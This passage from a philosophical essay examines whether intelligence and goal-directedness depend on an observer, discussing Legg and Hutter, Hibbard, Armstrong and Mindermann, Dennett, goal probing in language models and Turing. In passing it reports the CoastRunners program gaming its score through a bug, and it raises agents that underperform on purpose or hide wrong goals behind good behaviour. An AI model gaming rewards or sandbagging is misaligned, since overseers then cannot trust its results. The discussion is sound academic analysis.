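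- An ordinary AIXI can score almost zero on a rigged scale. The trick is to give nearly all the weight to an environment that pays nothing forever if the agent opens with AIXI's first action and pays the maximum forever if it opens with any other.
- Any rule that a computer can follow, including "do nothing", can score as close as one likes to the best possible score on some scale.

The last result holds because the best agent on a dogmatic scale follows the rule for as long as the rewards matter. All agents may score low on such a scale, but none does noticeably better than the one that does nothing.

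Leike and Hutter's proofs vary the machine and calculate what follows, without referring to an observer. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", which suggests that it depends on who is judging. Calling AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of machine, as they also do, describes their result more accurately.

### Doing without weights

One way to be fair would be to weight every environment equally. Legg and Hutter couldn't do this because they had infinitely many environments, but Hibbard tried it with a finite collection. He built on David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, under which all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all finite environments.

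Imagine, for example, a box with three buttons, each of which works only once and gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are eight such boxes. If an agent presses a button and receives 1, four boxes are still possible, and whichever button the agent tries next gives 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two. The same is true if the first button gives 0. Every strategy therefore averages 0.5 per press across the eight boxes.

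Hibbard's proof extends this to environments that respond to an agent's actions in more complicated ways. For every environment that gives a certain reward at a certain point, there is an otherwise identical one that gives a different reward there, so high rewards in some environments are offset by low rewards in others. If all environments with the same number of states are weighted equally, every agent has the same intelligence, which is the average of the possible rewards. The proof requires that an environment never return to an earlier state, which Hibbard thinks is true of the physical universe because of the second law of thermodynamics.

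A measure that treats all these environments alike therefore cannot distinguish Deep Blue from a coin. To be useful, it has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future. Legg and Hutter do this by favouring environments generated by short programs. Hibbard doubts this approach. He argues that Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs here are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions. He concedes, however, that if there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

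Hibbard's alternative was to set a minimum and a maximum program length, so that a few very short programs could not dominate. In the shorter version of the paper, published in 2009, he also proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. This justifies the weights without relying on anyone's opinion of the agents. But someone still has to decide that resemblance to our world is what matters, and which language captures it.

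Alexander tries to compare agents without numerical weights. He treats environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. The margin doesn't matter, just as it doesn't in Elo ratings. Because there are infinitely many voters, he can't simply count the votes, so he needs a rule for which sets of environments are large enough to win.

He takes it from the theory of elections. Arrow's impossibility theorem says that if finitely many voters rank three or more options, any rule that meets some modest conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible, and they correspond to what mathematicians call free ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets with these properties:

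- Of any set of environments and the set of all the rest, exactly one wins.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The environments that two winning sets have in common form a winning set too.

The ultrafilter is free if no single environment determines the result by itself. With such a rule, Alexander can compare any two agents, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

But either the environments whose first observation is an even number form a winning set, or the rest do. If the even ones do, nothing an agent achieves in the others can affect the result. With a different ultrafilter, only the others would affect it. Alexander acknowledges that two sets of voters may rank the same two agents in opposite orders. He counts this in favour of his approach, since different sets of voters might measure different kinds of intelligence. His method also can't be used to compare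 two actual programs, because mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an example of a free ultrafilter.

The original formula never allows negative rewards, and Alexander found that this hides another choice. If environments can take points away, one agent might stop playing as soon as it has a point, while another carries on and risks losing it. Alexander thinks that which agent is more intelligent should depend on how much risk we are prepared to accept.

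### The search for a natural machine

Defenders of universal intelligence can reply that nobody would seriously use these machines, because each designer built in the answer he wanted. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice to simple machines, and Hibbard later took up the idea. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the machine with the fewest internal states.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and a colleague, Joel Veness, used a simple machine based on BF, a programming language with very few instructions. They generated environments by sampling random programs, and the agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Minor changes to the machine left the results much the same. Legg and Veness call this a single data point, but they find it encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

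The experiment suggests that an ordinary choice of machine need not give absurd results, but it does not show that two equally ordinary machines would rank closely matched agents in the same order. The researchers also judged whether the test was working by comparing its results with their own expectations about which agents were more intelligent.

A principle that picks out the machine would be better, and Markus Müller looked for one in 2010. He considered machines that imitate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones, and asked what share each machine would have in the long run. A machine that others could easily imitate would get a large share and so count as natural. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful", because no stable set of shares exists.

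A simpler proposal is to accept only machines that are a short translation away from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone must choose the standard machine. This requirement can also still admit machines with dogmatic priors. Suppose such a prior makes AIXI follow a fixed rule whenever its expected reward for doing so is above 0.001. A machine with that prior needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. Translating in the other direction takes more bits because the translation must include the rule, but a rule such as "do nothing" has a short description.

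Someone could also rank one agent above another only if it scores higher under every reasonable choice of weights. Suppose a third agent, C, has values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in the example's three environments. A ranks above C whatever the weights are, but A and B are left unranked because their order depends on the weights. This compromise is attractive because people often say that neither of two colleagues is simply more intelligent than the other.

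No agent is in C's position once all computable environments count. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents whose results differ, each does better than the other in some environment. In the environment their proof constructs, once the two agents first act differently, one receives the maximum reward forever and the other receives nothing. Someone can use Hibbard's recipe to give that environment almost all the weight. No ranking holds under every possible choice of weights, so the compromise depends on what "reasonable" excludes. It could still preserve many rankings if people had a reason for excluding certain machines other than disliking the agents those machines rank highest.

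### A definition without an observer?

In April 2026, Kang-Sin Choi of Ewha Womans University in Seoul put forward a measure that avoids rewards altogether. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, claims that it "requires no observer". He calls it intelligence density:

intelligence density = log₂ N ÷ C

Here N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. A multiplication table for one-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 ÷ 700, or about 0.01. The school method of long multiplication, including the small table, takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length. Its density for n-digit numbers is about 6.6n ÷ 800, which is 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and 8 for 1,000-digit numbers, and grows without limit. Choi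 says that a system whose density grows this way "knows" multiplication, while a system that needs a longer table for each new range of numbers has only memorised it.

Requiring outputs to be independent prevents a system from earning credit for saying the same thing in many ways. Two outputs are independent if having one hardly shortens the program needed to produce the other. Choi answers the observer objection by arguing that independence is a fact about Kolmogorov complexity, "not about observers". He grants that people will disagree in practice. For example, a poet may think that "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" convey different things, while most readers would see a repetition. But Choi holds that the more discerning judge comes closer to the true complexity.

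However, Kolmogorov complexity has a true value only on a given machine, and Choi himself notes the additive constant. Two perfect judges using different machines could disagree about the poet's phrases without either making a mistake. Each phrase takes only about 100 bits in ordinary computer text, so the constant could easily determine their verdicts.

Choi can reply that he doesn't need exact values. Adding a constant to the length of a program cannot stop a quantity from growing without limit, so long multiplication should pass his test whichever machine is used. This seems right about the constant, and it makes his yes-or-no criterion less sensitive to the choice of machine than Legg and Hutter's ranking. But the criterion puts long multiplication, a chess program, a language model and a human brain in one class. To say which of them is more intelligent, Choi would have to compare their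 densities, which depend on further choices. Storing each number in a neural network with 16 bits instead of 32 doubles the network's density. A brain described by its synapses has a different density from the same brain described by its molecules.

N and C are also relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess. Choi does not consider this a defect, because he thinks intelligence is always "with respect to some domain". So his measure may not need an observer, but someone has to specify a domain and a level of description before it has a value.

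To get this independence, Choi leaves correctness out of the definition. A system can give endless, varied and wrong answers and still have a density that grows without limit. He calls such a system a "powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer", but few people would call it intelligent in the everyday sense. When he does bring in correctness, he makes it relative to the domain and, in matters of taste, to the people who judge.

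### Choosing tasks by their value to people

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and he takes the range of tasks from human experience rather than looking for a neutral set. This solves the problem of the unfair machine, because human experience doesn't consist mainly of an environment that punishes every departure from "do nothing". But a mind adapted to a very different life might score badly even if it has every ability it needs.

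Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that Chollet assumes there is a human range of tasks. Human abilities and circumstances vary, and critics of intelligence testing have long argued that standard tests fit some groups better than others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like health. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is desirable, so anyone who draws up a list of tasks has to decide what is worth doing.

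Proposed definitions and tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities like those of people, differ in which tasks they count. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee. A program could pass the money test and fail the coffee test because it cannot handle physical objects. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while admitting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Other researchers consider arithmetic essential.

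These examples suggest that any list of tasks reflects values. But the values that influence the choice of a task need not influence how it is marked. An accountant can check whether a program has made its million even if she thinks that making money takes no intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard the influence of values as a flaw. They want researchers to state their values openly and people besides the experts at large companies to have a say in them.

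### Measuring with incomplete knowledge

In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) set out to define intelligence by a system's inputs and outputs alone. Their formula adds together several components. One is how accurately the system's internal model represents the world, and another is how close its plans bring it to its goal, divided by the time it takes to plan. The rest measure how much the model, the plans and the speed improve with experience. Six weights set the importance of these components, and four more set the importance of different features of the world. The paper leaves all ten open, so the formula can't rank two systems until somebody chooses their values.

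Sritriratanarak and Garcia worry more about the limits of the tester's own knowledge and intelligence. To judge the accuracy of a system's model, a tester has to compare it with the real world, which she knows only incompletely. She can judge a plan only by comparing it with the plan she would have made. If a chess program discovered a connection between chess and some distant branch of mathematics, a tester who failed to see the connection would give the program no credit for it. They conclude that "an objective, absolute test of intelligence is likely impossible", although tests relative to the observer's own intelligence may be possible.

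This is a serious difficulty for anyone testing a system more intelligent than they are. But Sritriratanarak and Garcia describe the tester's result as biased, and a result can be biased only if it differs from a correct one. On their account, the program has found the connection, so the tester's ignorance limits only what she can find out about its intelligence.

### Standard or observer?

People who accept the same tasks may still have to decide which system is being tested. Suppose a laboratory gives the same language model the same puzzles twice. The first time, it uses a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and the model solves 60% of the puzzles. The second time, it uses a harness that also records what the model has already tried, and the model solves 95%.

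In Legg and Hutter's terms, the two scores belong to two different agents, because the software helps determine which action follows from a given history. People may prefer the higher score if they want to know what the model can do with the best available support, or the lower one if they want to compare models on equal terms. Neither score depends on how intelligent anyone at the laboratory thinks the model is.

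People who disagree about the weights can still agree that A's values in the three environments are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. They can also agree that A scores higher on the first machine and B on the second, just as a passenger and someone beside the track can agree about the passenger's speed relative to the train and to the track. But they cannot say that one agent is more intelligent without specifying a standard. Legg and Hutter's measure is therefore objective once the machine is fixed, but the formula gives no reason to choose one machine over another. Intelligence, as they define it, is relative to a standard but not observer-dependent.

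A defender of observer-dependence could still ask why everyone rejects the machine that puts "do nothing" at the top. If people reject it only because doing nothing doesn't seem intelligent to them, then their reactions to agents help select the standard, as Fred's taste selected the formula he called sexiness. Legg and Veness relied on such reactions when they checked that the agents they expected to do well did so.

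That alone doesn't settle the matter in the defender's favour, because people would also have rejected an early thermometer that showed ice as hotter than steam, and temperature doesn't depend on how things feel. But physicists later found an account of heat that didn't rely on anyone's sensations and could correct them. Müller's search for a natural machine was an attempt to find a similar account of intelligence, and it failed. Hibbard's proposal to copy the structure of the physical world might do better, provided people can choose which features to copy without first deciding which agents ought to win.

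## Is having a goal a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Anyone who defines intelligence as success at goals assumes that intelligent systems have goals. If Searle is right that unconscious things have purposes only because observers assign them, the definition still depends on observers to assign those systems' goals when the systems are unconscious, even after everyone has agreed on the tasks and their weights.

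### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it only three possible beliefs ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK.

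McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. But he considers such talk legitimate under his rule that people may ascribe a belief or a goal to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He judges usefulness separately, by whether the ascription helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

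Ascribing beliefs to thermostats did help McCarthy when his own house became too hot upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken, but a stuck valve kept the system from turning off the hot water. Similarly, when a large computer won't run someone's program, engineers can check whether it "believes" that the user has exhausted his quota, even if they know little about its internal workings.

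McCarthy did not think that people could ascribe whatever they liked. He wanted the whole set of ascribed beliefs and goals to meet several conditions, including these:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change sensibly when new information arrives.
- The machine should, by and large, do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes statements, they should express its beliefs, unless one of its goals involves lying.
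- The set should be economical, so a stone that does nothing gets no beliefs at all.

McCarthy could not prove that only one set of beliefs would meet the conditions, but he compared the problem to breaking a cipher. Someone who finds a key that turns a long coded message into sensible English will hardly ever find a second key that produces a different sensible message. He expected much the same of machines. If radically different sets of beliefs fitted equally well, he argued, we would already have noticed the ambiguity in what our friends believe. On this view, an observer discovers a machine's goals.

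### Dennett and Sutton

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, as when someone works out the path of a falling stone. The design stance relies on what a thing was designed to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because its makers built it to. The intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever would achieve those goals. Kasparov could not have calculated the electrical states of the chess computer Deep Blue during a game, but he could predict its play by assuming that it was trying to win and would find strong moves. For Dennett, this kind of predictive success is what justifies ascribing goals to a thing.

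Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), brought Dennett's idea into the definition of intelligence. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), Sutton starts from McCarthy's formula that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and argues that a goal-achieving system is one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. For example, a resident does best to think of her thermostat as trying to keep the house at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires. Sutton had made the same argument in an earlier essay. The software designer Andy Matuschak, in his notes on that essay, titled *Rich Sutton*, records the conclusion that having a goal is "in the relationship, not in the object".

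Together, the two definitions seem to make intelligence vary with the observer. The thermostat has a goal from the resident's point of view but not from the technician's, so it can have a little intelligence from her point of view and none from his.

However, being useful to someone is different from seeming useful to her. A key is useful to whoever has the matching lock, even if she thinks it is worthless. The resident's description helps her only because the thermostat keeps the temperature steady. If it stopped doing so, she could go on believing in its goal, but her predictions would fail. Sutton's account therefore makes goals relative to what an observer knows and needs to do, but not to her opinion of the machine. This brings him closer to observer-dependence than Legg and Hutter.

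### Any behaviour fits some goal

We can easily find a goal for anything. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. If that is its goal, it succeeds perfectly. Similarly, a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The choice of goal can also turn a success into a failure. In the earlier example of optimisation power, a system brought about the fourth best of 1,024 possible outcomes, which was worth 8 bits. If the preference order is reversed, the same outcome is fourth from the bottom, so 1,021 outcomes are at least as good. The score falls to log₂ (1,024 ÷ 1,021), or about 0.004 bits, although the system has done nothing differently. One of these figures can be the correct measure of the system's success at its own goal only if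 something about the system makes the corresponding ranking the system's own.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, investigated whether behaviour could settle this. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if he knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function would be compatible with it, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

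Most people would dismiss such a planner as absurd and look for a simpler explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help much. Applied to Deep Blue, their argument gives these five accounts of the same moves:

| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing |
|---|---|
| To win | Search for moves that serve the goal |
| None | Make these moves regardless |
| To make exactly these moves | Do whatever pays most at once |
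| To avoid exactly these moves | Do whatever pays least at once |
| To lose | Search for moves that defeat the goal |

All five accounts predict every move the machine would ever make, so watching more games cannot decide between them. The second, third and fourth don't need a long list of moves, because they can be stated using the first. For example, the second becomes "make the moves that a player who wanted to win would make, but want nothing", which adds only a few words. The last account is about as simple as the first, because it just reverses both the goal and the way of pursuing it.

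These results hold for programming languages in which such small changes take short programs. As with the reference machines in Hibbard's recipe, someone could design a strange language that favours the sensible account. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones because it must specify all her biases in detail. Even without this conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

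McCarthy's conditions rule out a player that wants to lose and keeps winning, because he requires a machine to do roughly what it believes will achieve its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one about what counts as rational or what an agent is likely to want that can't be learned from observation alone. They think people agree about one another's goals because people share such assumptions. That would explain why McCarthy's friends did not seem ambiguous to him, but it also weakens his comparison with a cipher. A player that wants to make exactly the moves it makes is perfectly rational, and its goal is nearly as simple to describe as the goal of winning.

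### Agents and devices

One response is to compare how well different explanations predict a system's behaviour, instead of asking which goal it really has. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's stances into such a comparison. It describes a *device* by a rule for how it reacts to its inputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it tries to achieve. It starts with equal odds for the two kinds of explanation, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the odds of whichever kind made the observed behaviour more probable.

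Their test takes place in a small maze with four coloured balloons, through which an experimenter steers a triangle. As a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. As an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route. The odds for four of the paths work out as follows:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
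| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach by accident. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, clearly counts as an agent. Although it only reacts to the current position, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its numerical settings.

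On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. Whether it seems to be an agent or a device depends on which explanations someone chooses to consider. The odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that it is an agent if the explanations include agents that change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 that it is a device if they include only agents with a fixed goal.

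Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on an observer's background knowledge and biases. But their observer is a calculation, so once someone has listed the possible explanations and their starting odds, anyone can work out the result, whatever they think of the triangle. The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by leaving most of the absurd explanations off the list. For example, the list doesn't include an agent that wants to avoid the blue balloon but always moves into it by mistake.

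### How goal-directed is a mouse?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In their main example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees some cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse then goes left or right. They find the best prediction of its movements that assumes it is pursuing the cheese with some level of skill. The mouse's score is how much better this prediction does than a coin toss, measured in natural logarithms.

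Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A coin toss gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, but they leave it out for simplicity. Their measure therefore shows how strongly the mouse's behaviour is connected with the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants it. By contrast, reversing the preference order greatly changes the result of Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation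 power.

The score also depends on which variables the researcher examines. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to take the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. In one experiment, they widened the target region that an optimal agent had to reach in a grid. The agent's score for its actual goal fell, since more ways of behaving would now succeed. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because it always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

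Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat now or just to claim the cheese for later. The mouse's behaviour may fit many of these goals equally well. Similarly, a tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that pursuing the hole looks the same as wandering about.

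That conclusion seems too strong. Some of these cases show only that one experiment cannot separate two goals, and a second experiment might. Researchers could swap the piece of cheese to find out whether the mouse wants any cheese or only that piece. How well a model fits a system also depends on the system's behavior, not on taste. A model that predicts the mouse will run from the cheese fits a cheese-seeking mouse badly. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which doesn't necessarily mean there is no goal. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment can decide how much detail belongs in the description of a goal.

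### Reference frames and observers

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, extend this kind of argument from goals to agency as a whole. They start from an account with four conditions, and argue that nobody can apply any of them without first making a choice:

- *An agent has a boundary.* If a person is holding a stick, the stick may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
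- *It is the source of its own actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that falls over has been hit by a wrecking ball. But whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables its author includes.
- *It has a goal.* Since any behaviour fits some goal, someone needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones like the rock's.
- *It adapts.* A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

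They call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that agency is always relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They don't settle whether intelligence requires agency, but if it does, the argument would apply to intelligence too. Whether a harness is part of the language model being tested is an example of the boundary problem.

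The comparison with physics suggests that agency is relative to a standard, as speed is. Abel and colleagues go further than this when they call the choice of standard arbitrary, because nobody has rules for agency like the exact ones physicists use to convert a speed from one frame to another. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide a basis for the choice, which would be a return to Dennett's view.

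In *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, the mathematician Patrizio Frosini (2008) makes the observer part of the definition of intelligence. He imagines a world made of a grid of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. An observer is a function that takes the state of the whole grid and returns the state of some entity and of its environment, or 0 if it does not find the entity. An entity is an unbroken run of nonzero outputs, and its lifetime is the length of that run. Frosini regards intelligence as the ability to adapt to changes in the environment, and he measures success at adapting by the entity's lifetime.

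In one of Frosini's examples, a small moving pattern called a glider collides with a block. The observer finds the glider in the first 15 states and not afterwards, so its life is over. In another, virtual robots fight in an arena while a referee program determines which are still alive. If a second referee counted a robot as dead as soon as it lost its weapons, the robot would have a shorter life in the same fight, and so less intelligence. Frosini does not allow anyone to overrule the chosen observer, because he thinks intelligence makes no sense without one.

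Frosini's definition has the form *I*(system; observer), and he says that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholder". But his observer only decides what exists and for how long, and the measure of intelligence follows from that. It never judges how clever a robot is, and it doesn't have to be human or even intelligent. If somebody published the observer's program, it would be a standard like any other. Unlike Legg and Hutter, Frosini accepts any observer, so no observer can be wrong about whether a robot is alive.

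### Patterns that predict

Dennett held that whether a system has a goal does not depend only on the observer. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that data contain a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 contain a pattern even if nobody looks at them, and someone who spots it can win money by betting on the next digit. In the same way, describing a system as having a goal is justified if it predicts what the system will do more efficiently than a list of its parts and their movements.

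McCarthy gave an example suggesting that even someone who knew all the physics would need such descriptions. He imagined robots living in a grid world like Frosini's. They know the rule that governs every cell and their world's initial state, so they can simulate its history. But the simulation runs more slowly than the world, so it never catches up with the present. McCarthy claimed, without proof, that a robot competing with others in this world would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

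This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people can assign goals as they please. Anyone who assumes that Deep Blue wants to lose and is good at losing will predict its moves badly. But the last account in the table above, that it wants to lose and always picks the wrong move for that purpose, predicts the same moves as the account that it wants to win and plays well. Predictive success can't show which of these two descriptions is right. Dennett conceded even more than this, allowing that two ways of ascribing beliefs to someone might both work well and still disagree in places, with no deeper fact to show which was right.

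The pattern can still be real. On either account, everyone who successfully predicts Deep Blue expects its moves to lead to wins, and that is enough to say how good it is at winning.

### Looking for goals inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour, so a natural reply is to look inside the system. Looking inside is also useful in practice because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with the wrong goals may behave well when good behaviour happens to serve them.

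In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside a language model that writes computer code. To count as a goal, something had to be present before the action, allow different means in different circumstances, and last while the action was under way. They gave the model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and stopped it just before it began one of them. They then took the combined output of 122 of its attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and inserted it into a separate run of the same model. This second run had no access to the original task, and they asked it to describe that task.

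At the end of the line before the new task, about 60% of the descriptions matched what the model went on to write. At the next line's indentation, three steps before the code for the task began, over 90% matched. When the researchers copied the same signal into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation in up to 96% of cases, using different code. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so these figures may be too high.

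The experiment shows that "it is about to check for palindromes" can describe a state inside the model that helps to cause what it does next. It also suggests that the reversed account explains nothing. If we define a goal as a state that tends to bring about its own fulfilment, then a signal that makes the model check for palindromes cannot be the goal of not checking. Someone had to choose that definition, but choosing what a word means does not make the state depend on an observer.

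The finding is limited because the researchers had written the tasks into the prompt, and they think the model keeps rereading them there as it works. Models of this size also did not reliably persist through obstacles, and many people would expect a system with a goal to do so. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general difficulty. Researchers who train a program to detect goals in other systems have to start with examples they already classify as goal-directed, so their classification affects what the program learns to detect.

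### When the tester supplies the goal

Legg and Hutter can avoid most of these problems because their test specifies the goal, and they don't try to discover what an agent wants. Reversing the preference order creates a different test, so it is unsurprising if a system passes one and fails the other.

This causes a problem when an agent isn't trying to pass. Suppose a conscript deliberately gives wrong answers in an intelligence test to avoid military service. He needs to know the right answers to be sure of missing them all, but his score will be very low. Similarly, an agent that was brilliant at avoiding reward would score almost zero on Legg and Hutter's formula. Anyone who still calls it intelligent has to credit it with a goal of its own, and then faces the problems above. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a partial remedy from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can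 do and then measure how much of that ability it uses on a given task.

Even when a tester supplies the goal, she has to decide exactly what counts as achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

The program failed if the goal was to finish the race and succeeded if the goal was to collect points. The tester can settle whether it succeeded by stating which goal she meant. But to know how the program will behave on another course, she still has to find out which goal better predicts what it does.

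## Did Turing think that whether a machine is intelligent depends on us?

A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a person mistakes it for a human being. The person's mistake might be only what the machine needs to pass, or it might be part of what makes the machine intelligent. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing in the second way, and her reading is the most developed case for the view that intelligence depends on an observer.

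### An "emotional concept"

Turing first described a test of this kind in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. One man might therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not. Proudfoot (2020) builds her argument in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* on this section.

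He went on to suggest "a little experiment" with three men. A and C are rather poor chess players. B works a "paper machine", following written rules with pencil and paper to make the moves a computer with those rules would make. C plays either A or the paper machine, with moves passed between two rooms, and tries to work out which opponent he has. Turing had carried out a less tidy version himself, and he thought C might find it quite difficult to tell. He also reported that a player facing a paper machine had the distinct impression that the opponent was "something alive".

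The sentence about state of mind and training concerns what people *regard* as intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence is as objective as weight could accept the sentence, because training also affects how well people guess weights. But Turing also wrote in the report that the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical", which sounds more like a claim about intelligence than about people's guesses.

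### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing replaced this question with a game, because answering it by studying how people commonly use the words would lead to a survey "such as a Gallup poll", which he called absurd. In the first stage of the game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. In the second stage, a computer takes the man's part and tries to pass for human, while a human takes the woman's. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the first stage.

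The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In a specimen exchange in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds he receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the witness was a machine. He also asks for a sonnet, and the witness replies that it never could write poetry. Turing kept the machine out of sight because he did not want to penalise it for failing to "shine in beauty competitions".

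In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing added that the interrogator should not be an expert about machines. He remarked that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard what it does as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. He said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes that we don't understand.

### How colour depends on observers

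Proudfoot takes "emotional concept" to be Turing's name for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Colour is the usual example:

*x* is red if and only if, in normal conditions, *x* looks red to normal observers.

A ripe tomato looks black in a dark cupboard, and some colour-blind people cannot tell it from a green one. It is still red, because a dark cupboard is not a normal condition for seeing colours and colour-blind people are not the formula's normal observers. So under the formula, particular people can be wrong about colours, even though it defines colour by how things look.

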